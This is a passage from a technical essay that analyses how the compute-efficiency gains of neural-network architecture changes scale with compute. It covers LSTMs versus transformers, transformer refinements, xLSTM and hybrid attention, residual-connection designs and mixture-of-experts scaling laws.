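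Most of that spread comes from the choice of the candidate budget. Repeating the calculation for an LSTM trained with 1.3×10^22 FLOPs gives multipliers from about 140 to 980, a factor of 7 instead of 78. The first calculation follows the LSTM's curve until it reaches the transformer's loss, somewhere between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOPs, and a small change in slope moves that point a long way. The second follows the curve only to 1.3×10^22 FLOPs, whatever its slope. The same runs therefore support a gap of several hundred times at 2023 budgets much better than a gap of several thousand.

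The evidence that the gap widens is stronger than the evidence for how much it widens. If the difference in exponents were a quarter smaller, the multiplier would still grow more than tenfold between the measured range and 2023 budgets under either convention. The speech results, from a different laboratory and a different kind of data, also suggest that the gap widens. The comparison by Kaplan and colleagues suggests a mechanism, since longer contexts give a transformer more to use. The evidence against a widening gap is the earlier finding, by Hestness and colleagues and by Bansal and colleagues, that exponents hardly change between architectures.

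### Short sequences

Gundlach and colleagues trained on sequences of 128 tokens, an eighth of the length Kaplan and colleagues used. If LSTMs fall behind mainly on tokens late in a long context, using such short sequences leaves out much of the transformer's advantage and makes the measured gap too small.

One detail of the set-up, by contrast, puts the LSTM at a disadvantage. To train an LSTM, software works backwards through the text to find how each earlier step contributed to an error. Gundlach and colleagues stopped this process after 32 tokens, a common way to save memory and time. The LSTM could still carry information in its state for more than 32 tokens, but it received no direct training signal for doing so, whereas the transformer learned from all 128 tokens. It is unknown which of the two effects is larger.

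Short sequences do not seem to spoil scaling laws in general. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced several of the main results on language-model scaling using two-layer transformers with a context of 100 tokens. This offers some reassurance about the transformer's curve but none about the LSTM's, which has to be extrapolated furthest.

### A plain LSTM with one layer

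The experiment uses a standard LSTM design that would have been available in 2012. Gundlach and colleagues left out variants developed after 2018, which is fair for a study of historical progress but means the result doesn't apply to modern recurrent models. They also left out the gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, citing a large comparison by Greff and colleagues (2016) in which such variants brought no improvement.

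Using only one layer is harder to justify at large scale. The researchers checked this choice by training two-layer LSTMs, which were noticeably worse at both the smallest and the largest size they tried. They also cite Droppo and Elibol, whose best LSTMs had one layer for every 256 units of width. No LSTM in the text experiment was wider than 256 units, so one layer is also consistent with that ratio.

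However, the same rule undermines the extrapolation. It calls for eight layers in an LSTM 2,048 units wide, but the fitted curve describes models that have one layer at every width. If extra layers help at that size, a well-built large LSTM would have a lower loss than the curve predicts, and the true multiplier would be smaller. Droppo and Elibol's LSTMs also used layer normalization, which keeps the network's internal values in a steady range, and residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer. Both help in training deep networks, so a check on a plain two-layer LSTM doesn't rule out that deeper ones with these features would do better.

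The LSTMs are also so small that an exponent measured on them may not describe larger ones. By Droppo and Elibol's parameter count, one LSTM layer of 256 units has about 530,000 parameters, roughly 5 percent of the 11.2 million in the largest LSTM. Nearly all the rest are in the table that represents the 50,257 possible tokens, so most of the LSTM's training compute goes into scoring the next token, not into reading the text. Larger LSTMs would divide their compute quite differently. In the largest transformer, the same table takes up less than half of the parameters. The problem resembles the distortion from embedding parameters that Pearce and Song found in Kaplan's fits.

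### Few studies of how to tune a large LSTM

Developers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They therefore started from the settings that Melis and colleagues (2017) had found best for a 10-million-parameter model. Some of those settings were suited to older LSTMs, which were trained on small datasets, often with many passes over the same text. Those LSTMs needed dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to stop it from memorizing, but dropout is unnecessary with web-scale text.

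Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of dropout on an LSTM with 3.3 million parameters, tuning the learning rate separately with and without it. The loss was 6.5 with the recommended dropout and 5.9 without it, so they turned dropout off everywhere. The result counters the objection that the LSTM needed dropout, but it also shows how much a single setting can matter. Under the LSTM's fitted exponent, lowering the loss from 6.5 to 5.9 is equivalent to multiplying compute by (4.6/4.0)^(1/0.067), or about 8. That is as large as the whole gap between the LSTM and the transformer at a loss of 5.3.

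A much smaller oversight could change the exponent. If the tuning is right for the smallest LSTM but leaves the loss of the largest about 0.08 too high, the true gap between the exponents is about a quarter smaller than the measured one. By the calculation above, that alone would lower the multiplier for a 2023 transformer from 3,600 to 500.

The transformer's exponent falls within the range that Porian and colleagues found with the same tokenizer and similar data, but no comparable study exists to check the LSTM's exponent on text. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that wide searches at every scale might find settings that narrow the gap or change how it grows. They cite the example of plain gradient descent, which researchers long thought inherently inferior to Adam for training transformers, until Srećković and colleagues (2025) found only a very small difference with the right settings.

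## Which other architecture changes keep their value as models grow?

Changes made to the transformer since 2017 seem to keep their value at larger scale, but most of them give only a small gain. Gundlach and colleagues compared a "Modern" transformer with a "Retro" one in which they reversed four of these changes: the activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer), normalization, the learning-rate schedule and position encoding (which marks where each token stands in the text). The table gives the compute multiplier for each new choice on its own, in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters.

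| Component | Retro | Modern | Multiplier on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU, which adds a learned gate | 1.17 |
| Position encoding | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Normalization | LayerNorm, after each layer | RMSNorm, before each layer | 1.87 for the new position, 1.09 for RMSNorm |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05 |

The Modern version is the transformer from their LSTM comparison. They trained the Retro one over the same range of sizes, which gives two scaling laws to compare:

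Retro: L = 1.9 + 74.9·C^(−0.089)

Modern: L = 1.9 + 86.2·C^(−0.093)

Gundlach and colleagues regard these exponents as nearly identical and call the four changes scale-invariant. If the 0.004 difference between the exponents is real, the multiplier grows as C^0.043, where C is the baseline compute budget. A ten-million-fold increase in compute would then double it, while the same increase would multiply the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 90. The stated fitting error is below 0.001 for both exponents, so fitting error probably doesn't explain the small rise, though slightly uneven tuning could.

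A flat curve for all four changes together does not prove that each change has a flat curve, because one multiplier could grow while another shrinks. Gundlach and colleagues did not fit a separate scaling law for each change. Rotary encoding's multiplier is the most likely to vary, because they expect its gain to depend on sequence length and trained on sequences of only 128 tokens.

### Separate gains overlap

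If the four gains were independent, the Modern transformer's multiplier over the Retro one would be their product, 3.55. The fitted curves give only 1.33 at a loss of 5.3. The comparison with the LSTM has a similar shortfall: the product of all the separate gains is 21.7, and the measured multiplier is 7.9. This second shortfall is not independent evidence, because the step from the LSTM to the Retro transformer contributes a factor of about 6 to both numbers, so the whole discrepancy comes from the same four changes.

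The gains appear to overlap less in the individual training runs than in the fitted curves. The runs give a gain of 2.7 for Modern over Retro, while the curves give 1.33. Multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55, which overstates the total by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7. The comparison is not exact, because the single-change tests used 20 tokens per parameter and the scaling runs used 40.

Gundlach and colleagues explain the overlap by imagining a modern car with a Model T engine. The engine might perform far worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Likewise, an old component can hurt performance more in a modern transformer than it did in its original design.

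### Two surveys of transformer variants

To test whether published improvements work outside their inventors' code, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reimplemented dozens of them in one codebase, mostly at around 220 million parameters. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly either minor changes, such as gated activation functions and RMSNorm, or modifications first developed in the same codebase. The researchers largely kept the baseline's hyperparameters, so some of the modifications that failed may only have needed tuning.

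*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters, including standard transformers, mixture-of-experts models, convolutional models and models with cheaper forms of attention. The best design changed from one size to another, so a ranking from a single size, such as the one Narang and colleagues produced, may not hold at another. The standard transformer scaled most dependably, although it was not the best at every size.

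Since then, gated activations, RMSNorm before each layer and rotary encoding have become standard, and Gundlach and colleagues use all three as their modern defaults. More ambitious replacements have improved, and their developers now usually test them at several model sizes.

### Recurrent networks and hybrids

xLSTM is a redesigned LSTM that can process all positions of a text in parallel during training. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, trained 380 xLSTMs and 292 transformers with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. Their budgets ran from 2.8×10^18 to 8.5×10^22 FLOPs, far beyond the range of the plain LSTM experiment. The best xLSTMs reached a lower loss than the best transformers throughout that range, so the multiplier is above 1. The scaling exponents suggest that it does not grow:

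| Exponent at | 22 tokens per parameter | 44 | 110 | 220 | 550 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| xLSTM | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

These fits leave out the irreducible loss, so their exponents can be compared with each other but not with the 0.093 of Gundlach and colleagues. The transformer's exponent is larger than xLSTM's at every ratio of tokens to parameters. Taken at face value, the exponents imply that xLSTM's multiplier shrinks by about 20 to 40 percent when compute grows 10,000-fold. Some of the gaps between exponents are small enough that rounding could account for most of them, so the multiplier is either flat or slowly falling. Beck and colleagues write that xLSTM "outscales" transformers, but in their data it leads because its loss curve is lower, not because the curve is steeper.

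xLSTM's lead over transformers might shrink as models grow, because it comes from avoiding attention's arithmetic. An xLSTM does the same amount of arithmetic per token however long the text is, while attention does more as the context grows. Beck and colleagues found that the best models of both designs fall close to a single line relating loss to model size. xLSTM is ahead because its layers use less compute, which leaves more for a larger model. As a transformer gets wider, attention's arithmetic grows in proportion to the width, but most of the rest grows with the square of the width. At a fixed context length, attention therefore takes up a smaller share of the compute in larger models, and replacing it saves a smaller fraction. Longer contexts raise attention's share, and Beck and colleagues found that xLSTM's advantage grew as the context went from 2,048 to 8,192 to 16,384 tokens.

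xLSTM's own developers ran the baseline, using a training recipe they had derived from an earlier xLSTM. One check supports them: the best transformer size grew with compute at almost the same rate as in a comparable experiment by Porian and colleagues (an exponent of 0.575 against 0.571). However, they did not tune the learning rate, batch size and optimizer settings separately for each model size. Their transformer also followed the design of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, so the comparison says little about xLSTM's standing against the best current transformers.

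Many developers now combine the two approaches. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that linear attention replaces the growing store of past tokens with a state of fixed size, much as an LSTM does. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI uses three linear attention layers for every layer of full attention, so that some layers can still look up any earlier token directly. Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* (2025) reports a compute multiplier of about 1.16 for this hybrid over a model with only full attention. Moonshot ran both sides of that comparison, and a single figure cannot show whether the gain grows or shrinks as models grow.

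Results from finished models are harder to interpret. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports Moonshot's claim that it trained its 2026 model, Kimi K3, about 2.5 times as efficiently as the previous version. That figure combines the effects of the new attention layers, a change to the residual connections, a sparser mixture of experts and better data, so it doesn't isolate what the attention layers contributed. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a hybrid from Alibaba that beats a predecessor on eight of fourteen benchmarks while using 6 billion parameters per token, compared with the predecessor's 17 billion. This model also differs from its predecessor in several ways.

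Hybrids can also change the value of older components. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that Kimi K3 has no position encoding in any layer. This is probably because its linear-attention layers read the tokens in order and so already carry information about position. Gundlach and colleagues measured a multiplier of 1.44 for rotary encoding in small ablations, but that was in a transformer with attention in every layer.

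### Changes to the residual connection

In a standard transformer, residual connections add each layer's output to a running total, and later layers receive only that total. The total grows with depth, so each new output makes up a smaller share of it, and the contributions of early layers are harder to recover in later ones.

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 are meant to fix this. Moonshot's *Attention Residuals* (2026) replaces the running total with a weighted average of earlier outputs, with weights that depend on the token. A "block" version reduces the overhead by averaging over groups of layers. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (MSAR; Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends Moonshot's idea by giving each layer several views of the earlier outputs, which blend in different numbers of preceding tokens. Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) keep several running totals and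 mix them at every layer. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) makes the running total wider than the layers that read it, and *Review Residuals* (2026) scales each layer's output by a learned gate that depends on the output itself.

| Design | Multiplier over standard residuals | Models tested | Who ran the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Attention Residuals | 1.25 | Five sizes | Its developers |
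| Block Attention Residuals, rerun | 1.35 on average | Four mixture-of-experts sizes | Qin and colleagues |
| mHC | 1.30 on average | The same four | Qin and colleagues |
| MSAR | 1.58 on average | The same four | Its developers, Qin and colleagues |
| Hierarchical Residuals | 1.30 at a loss of 3.00 | 70 million to 626 million parameters | Its developers |
| Review Residuals | No gain up to 320 million parameters, a gain at 590 million, a larger one at 1 billion | Up to about 1 billion parameters | Its developers |

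The two figures for Attention Residuals are the best evidence in the table. Qin and colleagues were promoting a rival design and had no reason to overstate the gain from Moonshot's, yet they found a slightly larger gain than Moonshot did. Their figure of 1.58 for MSAR has not been independently checked.

Attention Residuals also has published scaling curves. jiufengblog's *Attention Residuals*, a summary of Moonshot's paper, gives them as follows:

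Standard residuals: L = 1.891·C^(−0.057)

Block version: L = 1.870·C^(−0.058)

Full version: L = 1.865·C^(−0.057)

The full version has the same exponent as the baseline, so its multiplier is constant at about 1.27. The block version's exponent is larger by 0.001, which would make its multiplier grow by about 4 percent for every tenfold increase in compute and overtake the full version's at about 15 of the compute units used in the fit. But the block version approximates the full one and is unlikely to beat it, so the extra 0.001 is probably due to rounding or noise, and both multipliers are best treated as constant.

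The shapes of the other curves are less clear because Qin and colleagues give averages over four sizes. An average of 1.35 could come from a flat multiplier or from one that fell from 1.5 to 1.2. From 18 billion to 28 billion parameters, the average benchmark lead over standard residuals rose from 4.3 points to 4.8 for Attention Residuals but fell from 4.2 to 2.8 for mHC. This hints that mHC's gain fades as models grow, but two sizes are too few to show it.

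Review Residuals is the only design in the table whose gain clearly rises with model size. However, the evidence for this comes from the two largest models, and its developers have yet to test it with compute-optimal training on real text. The design gave no gain at 320 million parameters, so anyone who tested it only at that size would have rejected it.

A theory of depth suggests why a residual change might have a growing multiplier. Loss has been observed to fall in inverse proportion to depth, and *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) connects this with layers that behave like an ensemble, averaging many similar estimates. A design that got layers to do more distinct work might make loss fall faster with depth and so change the exponent, though Moonshot's curves show no sign of this.

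As with the components inside the transformer, these gains overlap. Qin and colleagues found that, on a 10-billion-parameter model, Attention Residuals lowered the loss by 0.031 and mHC by 0.027. Using both lowered it by 0.037, less than the 0.058 sum of the separate reductions.

Both designs are already used at much larger scale, in models with over a trillion parameters. Qin and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses mHC and Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals. This shows that the designs work at that size, but measuring how much compute they save would require a matching run with standard residuals. Raschka puts the training overhead of Attention Residuals at about 4 percent, which would reduce a multiplier of 1.25 to about 1.2. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model that uses the block version, explains that a naive implementation of the full version triples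 the memory needed for saved intermediate results. The model's developers avoid this by recomputing some of those results.

### Gains that small tests miss

Some changes have a multiplier near 1 in small tests because they prevent a problem that small models don't have. Suppose a design flaw makes every layer amplify its signal by 5 percent. The signal grows 2.7-fold over 20 layers, which training can probably tolerate, but almost 350-fold over 120 layers. If the large run breaks down before it reaches the target loss, the fix has no finite multiplier, because the baseline cannot match it with any amount of compute.

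mHC includes a safeguard of this kind. The original hyper-connections let a model learn any mixture of its running totals. mHC requires the weights in each row and column of the mixing table to be non-negative and sum to 1, so that repeated mixing cannot amplify the signal. *Review Residuals* likewise found that one form of its gate trained stably at a depth where another form failed. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules, which save little compute in their tests but make training noticeably more reliable.

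Other changes help only with long texts. A transformer stores numbers for earlier tokens, and in a long context these take up a lot of memory. The 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how developers reduced this memory use. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, shares one set of stored numbers among all the parallel parts of an attention layer. It made longer contexts practical, but at any given context length it performed worse than the original form of attention. Two later methods, grouped-query attention and multi-head latent attention, recovered most of the lost quality while keeping memory use low.

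A test at a short, fixed context length would have given multi-query attention a multiplier below 1, and a developer who relied on that test would have dropped it. The essay calls such changes very important but gives no number for them. Part of their value comes outside training, so a multiplier based on training compute leaves it out. For example, Beck and colleagues found that with a prompt of 16,000 tokens, xLSTMs took 30 to 50 percent less time than transformers of the same size to produce the first token of a reply.

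## Does the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grow with compute?

The advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary transformers grows with compute, according to two studies that increased the training data along with model size. An earlier study that held the amount of data fixed found that the advantage shrinks.

In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, every token passes through the whole of the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces such a layer with many separate networks called experts and a small router. The router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. The model's total parameters, which include every expert, determine how much memory it needs, while its active parameters, the ones used for a given token,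 determine how much arithmetic it does per token.

Ling-mini-beta, a test model from the Chinese company Ant Group, is a typical example. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes layers in which a router picks 12 of 384 experts for each token, and every token also uses one shared expert. So 13 of 385 experts work on each token, an activation ratio of 3.4 percent. The model has 17.5 billion total parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active.

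Granularity measures how finely a design divides its experts. Tian and colleagues define it as twice the model's width divided by an expert's width. Ling-mini-beta is 2,048 units wide and its experts are 384 wide, so its granularity is 10.7, although the paper lists it as 12. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) gives a simple example of why small experts help. A model that must handle three topics in three languages needs nine experts, one for each combination, if each token uses only one expert. If each token uses two smaller experts, the model needs only six, three for the topics and three for the languages.

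### A benefit that shrank with model size

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models at DeepMind. They used six base sizes, between 2 and 512 experts, three kinds of router, and dense models for comparison. Leaving out a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, their law is

log L = a·log N + b·log E + c·log N·log E + d,

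where L is the loss, N the number of active parameters and E the number of experts. For the best router, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009. The negative b means that more experts lower the loss. The positive c means that they lower it less in a larger model, and at about 10^12 active parameters the benefit disappears.

Clark and colleagues also convert the gain into an effective parameter count, the size of the dense model that would reach the same loss. The table shows this count for 64 experts, calculated from their rounded coefficients with the correction included. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so compute is proportional to active parameters, and the last column can also be read as a compute multiplier.

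| Active parameters | Dense model with the same loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 460 million | 4.6 |
| 1 billion | 3.1 billion | 3.1 |
| 10 billion | 21 billion | 2.1 |
| 100 billion | 150 billion | 1.5 |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.0 |

The crossover is at 937 billion active parameters for the best router, and at 85 billion and 83 billion for the other two. Clark and colleagues still recommended routing for any base model of up to 1.3 billion parameters and expected it to help well beyond that size. They warned that the crossover points hold only for the amount of data they used and would probably rise with more.

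Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. A model with 15 million active parameters saw about 8,700 tokens per parameter, while one at the 937-billion-parameter crossover would see 0.14. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier laws, and only the one from Clark and colleagues lacks a term for training data.

### A benefit that grew

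Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied the two things that Clark and colleagues had kept fixed, the length of training and the size of the experts. They trained over 100 models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters on 16 billion to 130 billion tokens. Every mixture-of-experts layer had 64 times the parameters of an ordinary one. They fitted

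L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β,

where G is granularity, N is now the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Then they found the best combination of all three for each compute budget, counting the router's own arithmetic.

The best mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOPs matched a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and this multiplier exceeded 40 above 10^25 FLOPs. The best granularity, which is how many times smaller each expert is than an ordinary feed-forward layer, rose from 8 at about 3×10^18 FLOPs to 64 at 5×10^25. Experts as large as an ordinary feed-forward layer, the standard choice until then, were almost never the best.

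This result is better evidence that the advantage grows with compute than of how much it grows. By the 6ND rule, the largest run used at most about 7×10^19 FLOPs, so the figure of 40 relies on extrapolating by more than five orders of magnitude. Recalculating the multiplier from the published coefficients and optimal losses gives about 19 at 2×10^20 FLOPs and 28 at 5×10^25. Rounding in the coefficients could explain most of the gap between 28 and 40, so the figure is sensitive to small changes in them.

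### Why the two studies disagree

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the fixed training length of 130 billion tokens. They argue that mixture-of-experts models need longer training than dense ones. If models grow while the data stay the same, both kinds become undertrained, and this hurts mixture-of-experts models more.

A plausible explanation is that each expert learns only from the tokens the router sends it. In Ling-mini-beta, an average expert receives one token in 32. Tian and colleagues also found that, for a given compute budget, the best mixture-of-experts model is smaller and trains on more data than the best dense one. At 10^20 FLOPs, their fits give an optimum of about 34 billion tokens for a mixture of experts and 22 billion for a dense model. With a fixed dataset, a mixture of experts therefore runs short of data before a dense model does.

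The fitted law of Krajewski and colleagues, however, doesn't reproduce the crossover it is supposed to explain. The loss due to limited data is 30.8·D^(−0.147) for a mixture of experts and 26.7·D^(−0.127) for a dense model. The two are equal when D is about 1,300 tokens, and beyond that the mixture of experts has the lower value. At 130 billion tokens, the values are 0.72 and 1.04. That difference exceeds any advantage the dense model gains from the other term, so the law predicts a lower loss for the mixture of experts at every model size, even with the data held fixed.

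Training length is still the most likely main cause, given the mechanism and the warning from Clark and colleagues, but better routers and finer experts may account for some of the change between 2022 and 2024. On the same 130 billion tokens, replacing the weakest router with the best raised the crossover from 83 billion to 937 billion parameters. Clark and colleagues also used full-sized experts and placed them in every other layer.

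### Efficiency leverage

Tian and colleagues made the most careful estimate of how the compute multiplier of mixture-of-experts models over a dense baseline changes with compute. They call this multiplier "efficiency leverage". They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion total parameters each.

They first searched for the best learning rate and batch size at budgets from 3×10^17 to 3×10^20 FLOPs, separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models. The best batch size was larger for mixture-of-experts models, probably because each expert learns from only part of the batch. Then they varied one design feature at a time, at budgets up to 3×10^20 FLOPs, and trained each model on more than three times its optimal number of tokens to imitate common practice.

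Lower activation ratios always helped, down to the lowest they tried, 0.8 percent. Granularity had an optimum near 12: larger experts were worse, and so were smaller ones, especially when the router spread tokens unevenly. The multiplier rose with compute for every design. With its coefficients filled in and a negligible term dropped, their formula is

multiplier = (A + 0.0163)^p, where p = 1.23 − 0.0761·log₁₀C − 0.117·log₂G + 0.0167·(log₂G)².

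A is the activation ratio, C is the compute budget, and G is the granularity. The paper does not state the bases of the logarithms, but the bases used here reproduce its predictions.

For an activation ratio of 3.1 percent and a granularity of 12, the base is 0.031 + 0.0163 = 0.0473, and the two granularity terms add up to −0.205. At 10^20 FLOPs, p is 1.23 − 1.522 − 0.205 = −0.497, and the multiplier is 0.0473^(−0.497), or about 4.6. At 10^22 FLOPs, p falls to −0.649 and the multiplier rises to 7.2, which is the paper's headline prediction of "over 7x".

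| Activation ratio | Granularity | 10^20 FLOPs | 10^22 FLOPs | 10^24 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 3.1% | 12 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| 0.8% | 12 | 6.3 | 11 | 20 |

For the design in the middle row, the multiplier grows as C^0.10. If C is the candidate budget, the mixture of experts has a scaling exponent about 10 percent larger than the dense model's. The transformer's multiplier over the LSTM grows much faster, since their exponents differ by 39 percent. The multiplier also grows faster for sparser mixture-of-experts designs, as C^0.12 at an activation ratio of 0.8 percent.

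Only the first column of results lies within the range of the experiments. Tian and colleagues fitted the formula to multipliers below 6, and it accurately predicted the higher ones. No run in these sweeps used more than 3×10^20 FLOPs, so this tested the formula on sparser designs but not on larger budgets. The formula also assumes that the features of a design act largely independently, which was not true of the transformer refinements in the previous section.

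### The test with Ling-mini-beta

To check the prediction at larger scale, Tian and colleagues trained the mixture-of-experts model Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same 1 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, Ling-mini-beta used about 5×10^21 FLOPs and the dense model about 3.7×10^22, 7.2 times as much. For Ling-mini-beta's exact design, the formula predicts a multiplier of 6.5 at Ling-mini-beta's compute budget and 7.9 at the dense model's.

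The dense model learned faster at first, and Ling-mini-beta caught up only with long training. By the end, their losses differed by about 0.01. According to the paper's introduction, Ling-mini-beta had the lower loss, but the detailed account describes it as nearly matching the dense model. If Ling-mini-beta was 0.01 worse, the multiplier is closer to 6 than to 7, because a difference of that size corresponds to almost 20 percent of compute under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. Either way, the test supports a multiplier well above the 4.6 predicted at 10^20 FLOPs.

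Average benchmark scores were also close, at 45.5 for Ling-mini-beta and 44.0 for the dense model, though some individual scores differed widely. Ling-mini-beta led by 16 points on HumanEval-Plus, a programming test, but scored 35.7 on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 48.0 for the dense model. A multiplier based on BBH would be much smaller than one based on loss.

### Is it 5 or 20 at the same budget?

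At 10^20 FLOPs, Tian and colleagues' formula gives a multiplier of about 5, while Krajewski and colleagues give 20. Tian and colleagues offer three reasons for the difference. Krajewski and colleagues used a sparser design, with one expert in 64 active instead of one in 32. They defined granularity by the width of an ordinary feed-forward layer, so the same granularity value refers to experts twice as large as in Tian and colleagues' study. They also used the same training settings for every compute budget, while Tian and colleagues chose new settings for each.

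The design differences explain little of the gap. Entering the sparser design and the converted granularity into Tian and colleagues' formula raises the multiplier only from 4.6 to 5.5 at 10^20 FLOPs. Most of the remaining factor of nearly four could come from training settings that suited one kind of model better than the other, or from extrapolating the dense curve to the 2×10^21 FLOPs that Krajewski and colleagues' dense baseline needs at that point. Tian and colleagues' lower estimate is the better guide because they tuned both kinds of model and tested their prediction with a larger pair.

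The growth rates are closer to each other than the levels are. A multiplier that rises from 20 to 40 over five orders of magnitude of compute grows as about C^0.06, while the formula gives C^0.10.

### More experts at Microsoft

Microsoft AI measured what happens when the number of experts rises from 256 to 512 and 1,024 while each token still uses 8. It trained a series of models of increasing size for each number of experts. The values marked on its charts, read as multipliers over 256 experts, differ by the kind of text:

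| Evaluation category | 512 experts | 1,024 experts |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| Science and engineering | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Mathematics | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Code | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| Multilingual | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Weighted average | 1.19 | 1.35 |

Quadrupling the experts helped general knowledge the most and multilingual text the least. General knowledge may have gained the most because additional parameters are useful for storing facts. The values compare different numbers of experts, not different compute budgets, so they do not show by themselves that the gain grows with scale. They are an independent check on Tian and colleagues' formula, which gives 1.26 and 1.48 for the same two steps at 10^21 FLOPs and a granularity of 12. Microsoft AI's gains are somewhat smaller, as expected, since only half of the layers in its design have experts.

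### Can adding experts change the exponent?

Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, proves upper limits on the error of an idealized mixture-of-experts model. The limit has three parts:

N_act^(−2β/d) + N_act/n + R/n.

N_act is the number of active parameters, n the number of training examples, β the smoothness of the function to be learned, and d the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary. R measures the difficulty of learning where to send tokens. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of experts. Going from 256 to 1,024 experts, with 8 in use, raises it by 31 percent. The exponents are the same as for a dense network with N_act parameters, so in this theory adding experts mainly changes the constants, which would make the multiplier roughly constant.

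This result is a worst-case limit on squared error for smooth functions, not a prediction of a language model's loss, so it does not refute the measured growth. Zoubeirou a Mayaki allows for larger gains in practice if experts specialize in ways that the proof cannot assume. Under the theory, any increase in the exponent has to come from such specialization or from the training process. The measured increase is only about 10 percent, so uneven tuning could produce some of it.

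The best design also changes with compute. In *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied the ratio of compute in the experts to compute in attention and found that the best ratio rises as a power of the training budget, more steeply when a larger share of the experts is active. With 3 percent active, the best ratio in their fit rises by about 30 percent for every tenfold increase in compute. A design that kept the ratio from a small experiment would therefore move away from the optimum as compute grew, and its multiplier would grow more slowly than if the ratio were adjusted. The loss is probably modest, because Tian and colleagues found that giving attention anywhere from 20 to 50 percent of the compute made little difference.

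### Memory, data and training time

Comparing models at equal FLOPs does not account for memory. Ling-mini-beta matches a dense model's performance with a seventh of the arithmetic, but it has almost three times as many parameters to store. A developer limited by memory would want to compare it with a dense model that also has 17.5 billion parameters, which would be a much stronger baseline.

Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) made that kind of comparison in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, holding total parameters, training compute and data equal. The mixture of experts still won if its activation ratio was within a suitable range. It had to process more tokens to use the same compute, because it does less arithmetic per token. With Ling-mini-beta's proportions, it would process about 20 times as many tokens as a dense model of the same total size.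 Li and colleagues found that repeating the same data could supply the extra tokens. The supply of data also matters for the growth of the multiplier, because the two studies that found growth increased the data with the budget. A developer who runs out of new text would move back towards the conditions of Clark and colleagues' study.

Mixtures of experts also tend to run less efficiently on hardware. Their experts are usually on different chips, so tokens have to move between chips in every mixture-of-experts layer. In a small model that Krajewski and colleagues tested, a granularity of 16 was worse than 8 when measured in time, because the time spent on routing outweighed the gain.

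Microsoft AI's comparison of layouts, described in the opening section, shows how large such effects can be. The alternative with experts in every layer and a shared expert had a multiplier of 1.03 in FLOPs but 0.82 in training time. Without the shared expert, the figures were 0.94 and 0.73. In both cases, measuring time instead of FLOPs lowered the multiplier by more than a fifth, although the ratio of total to active parameters was the same as in Microsoft AI's own layout. Microsoft AI also chose 512 experts for its final model to keep it efficient to train and use, even though 1,024 experts needed about 12 percent less compute to reach the same loss.

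These overheads lower the multiplier but don't necessarily stop it from growing. If a mixture of experts took twice as long per FLOP as a dense model at every scale, the predicted multipliers of 4.6 and 7.2 would become 2.3 and 3.6 in training time. To cancel the growth, the slowdown would have to worsen by a factor of 1.6 for every hundredfold increase in compute. That could happen if larger models need more communication between chips. Neither source tests this, because Tian and colleagues counted only FLOPs and Microsoft AI compared two mixtures of experts with each other, not with a dense model.

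### The flat factor of 2

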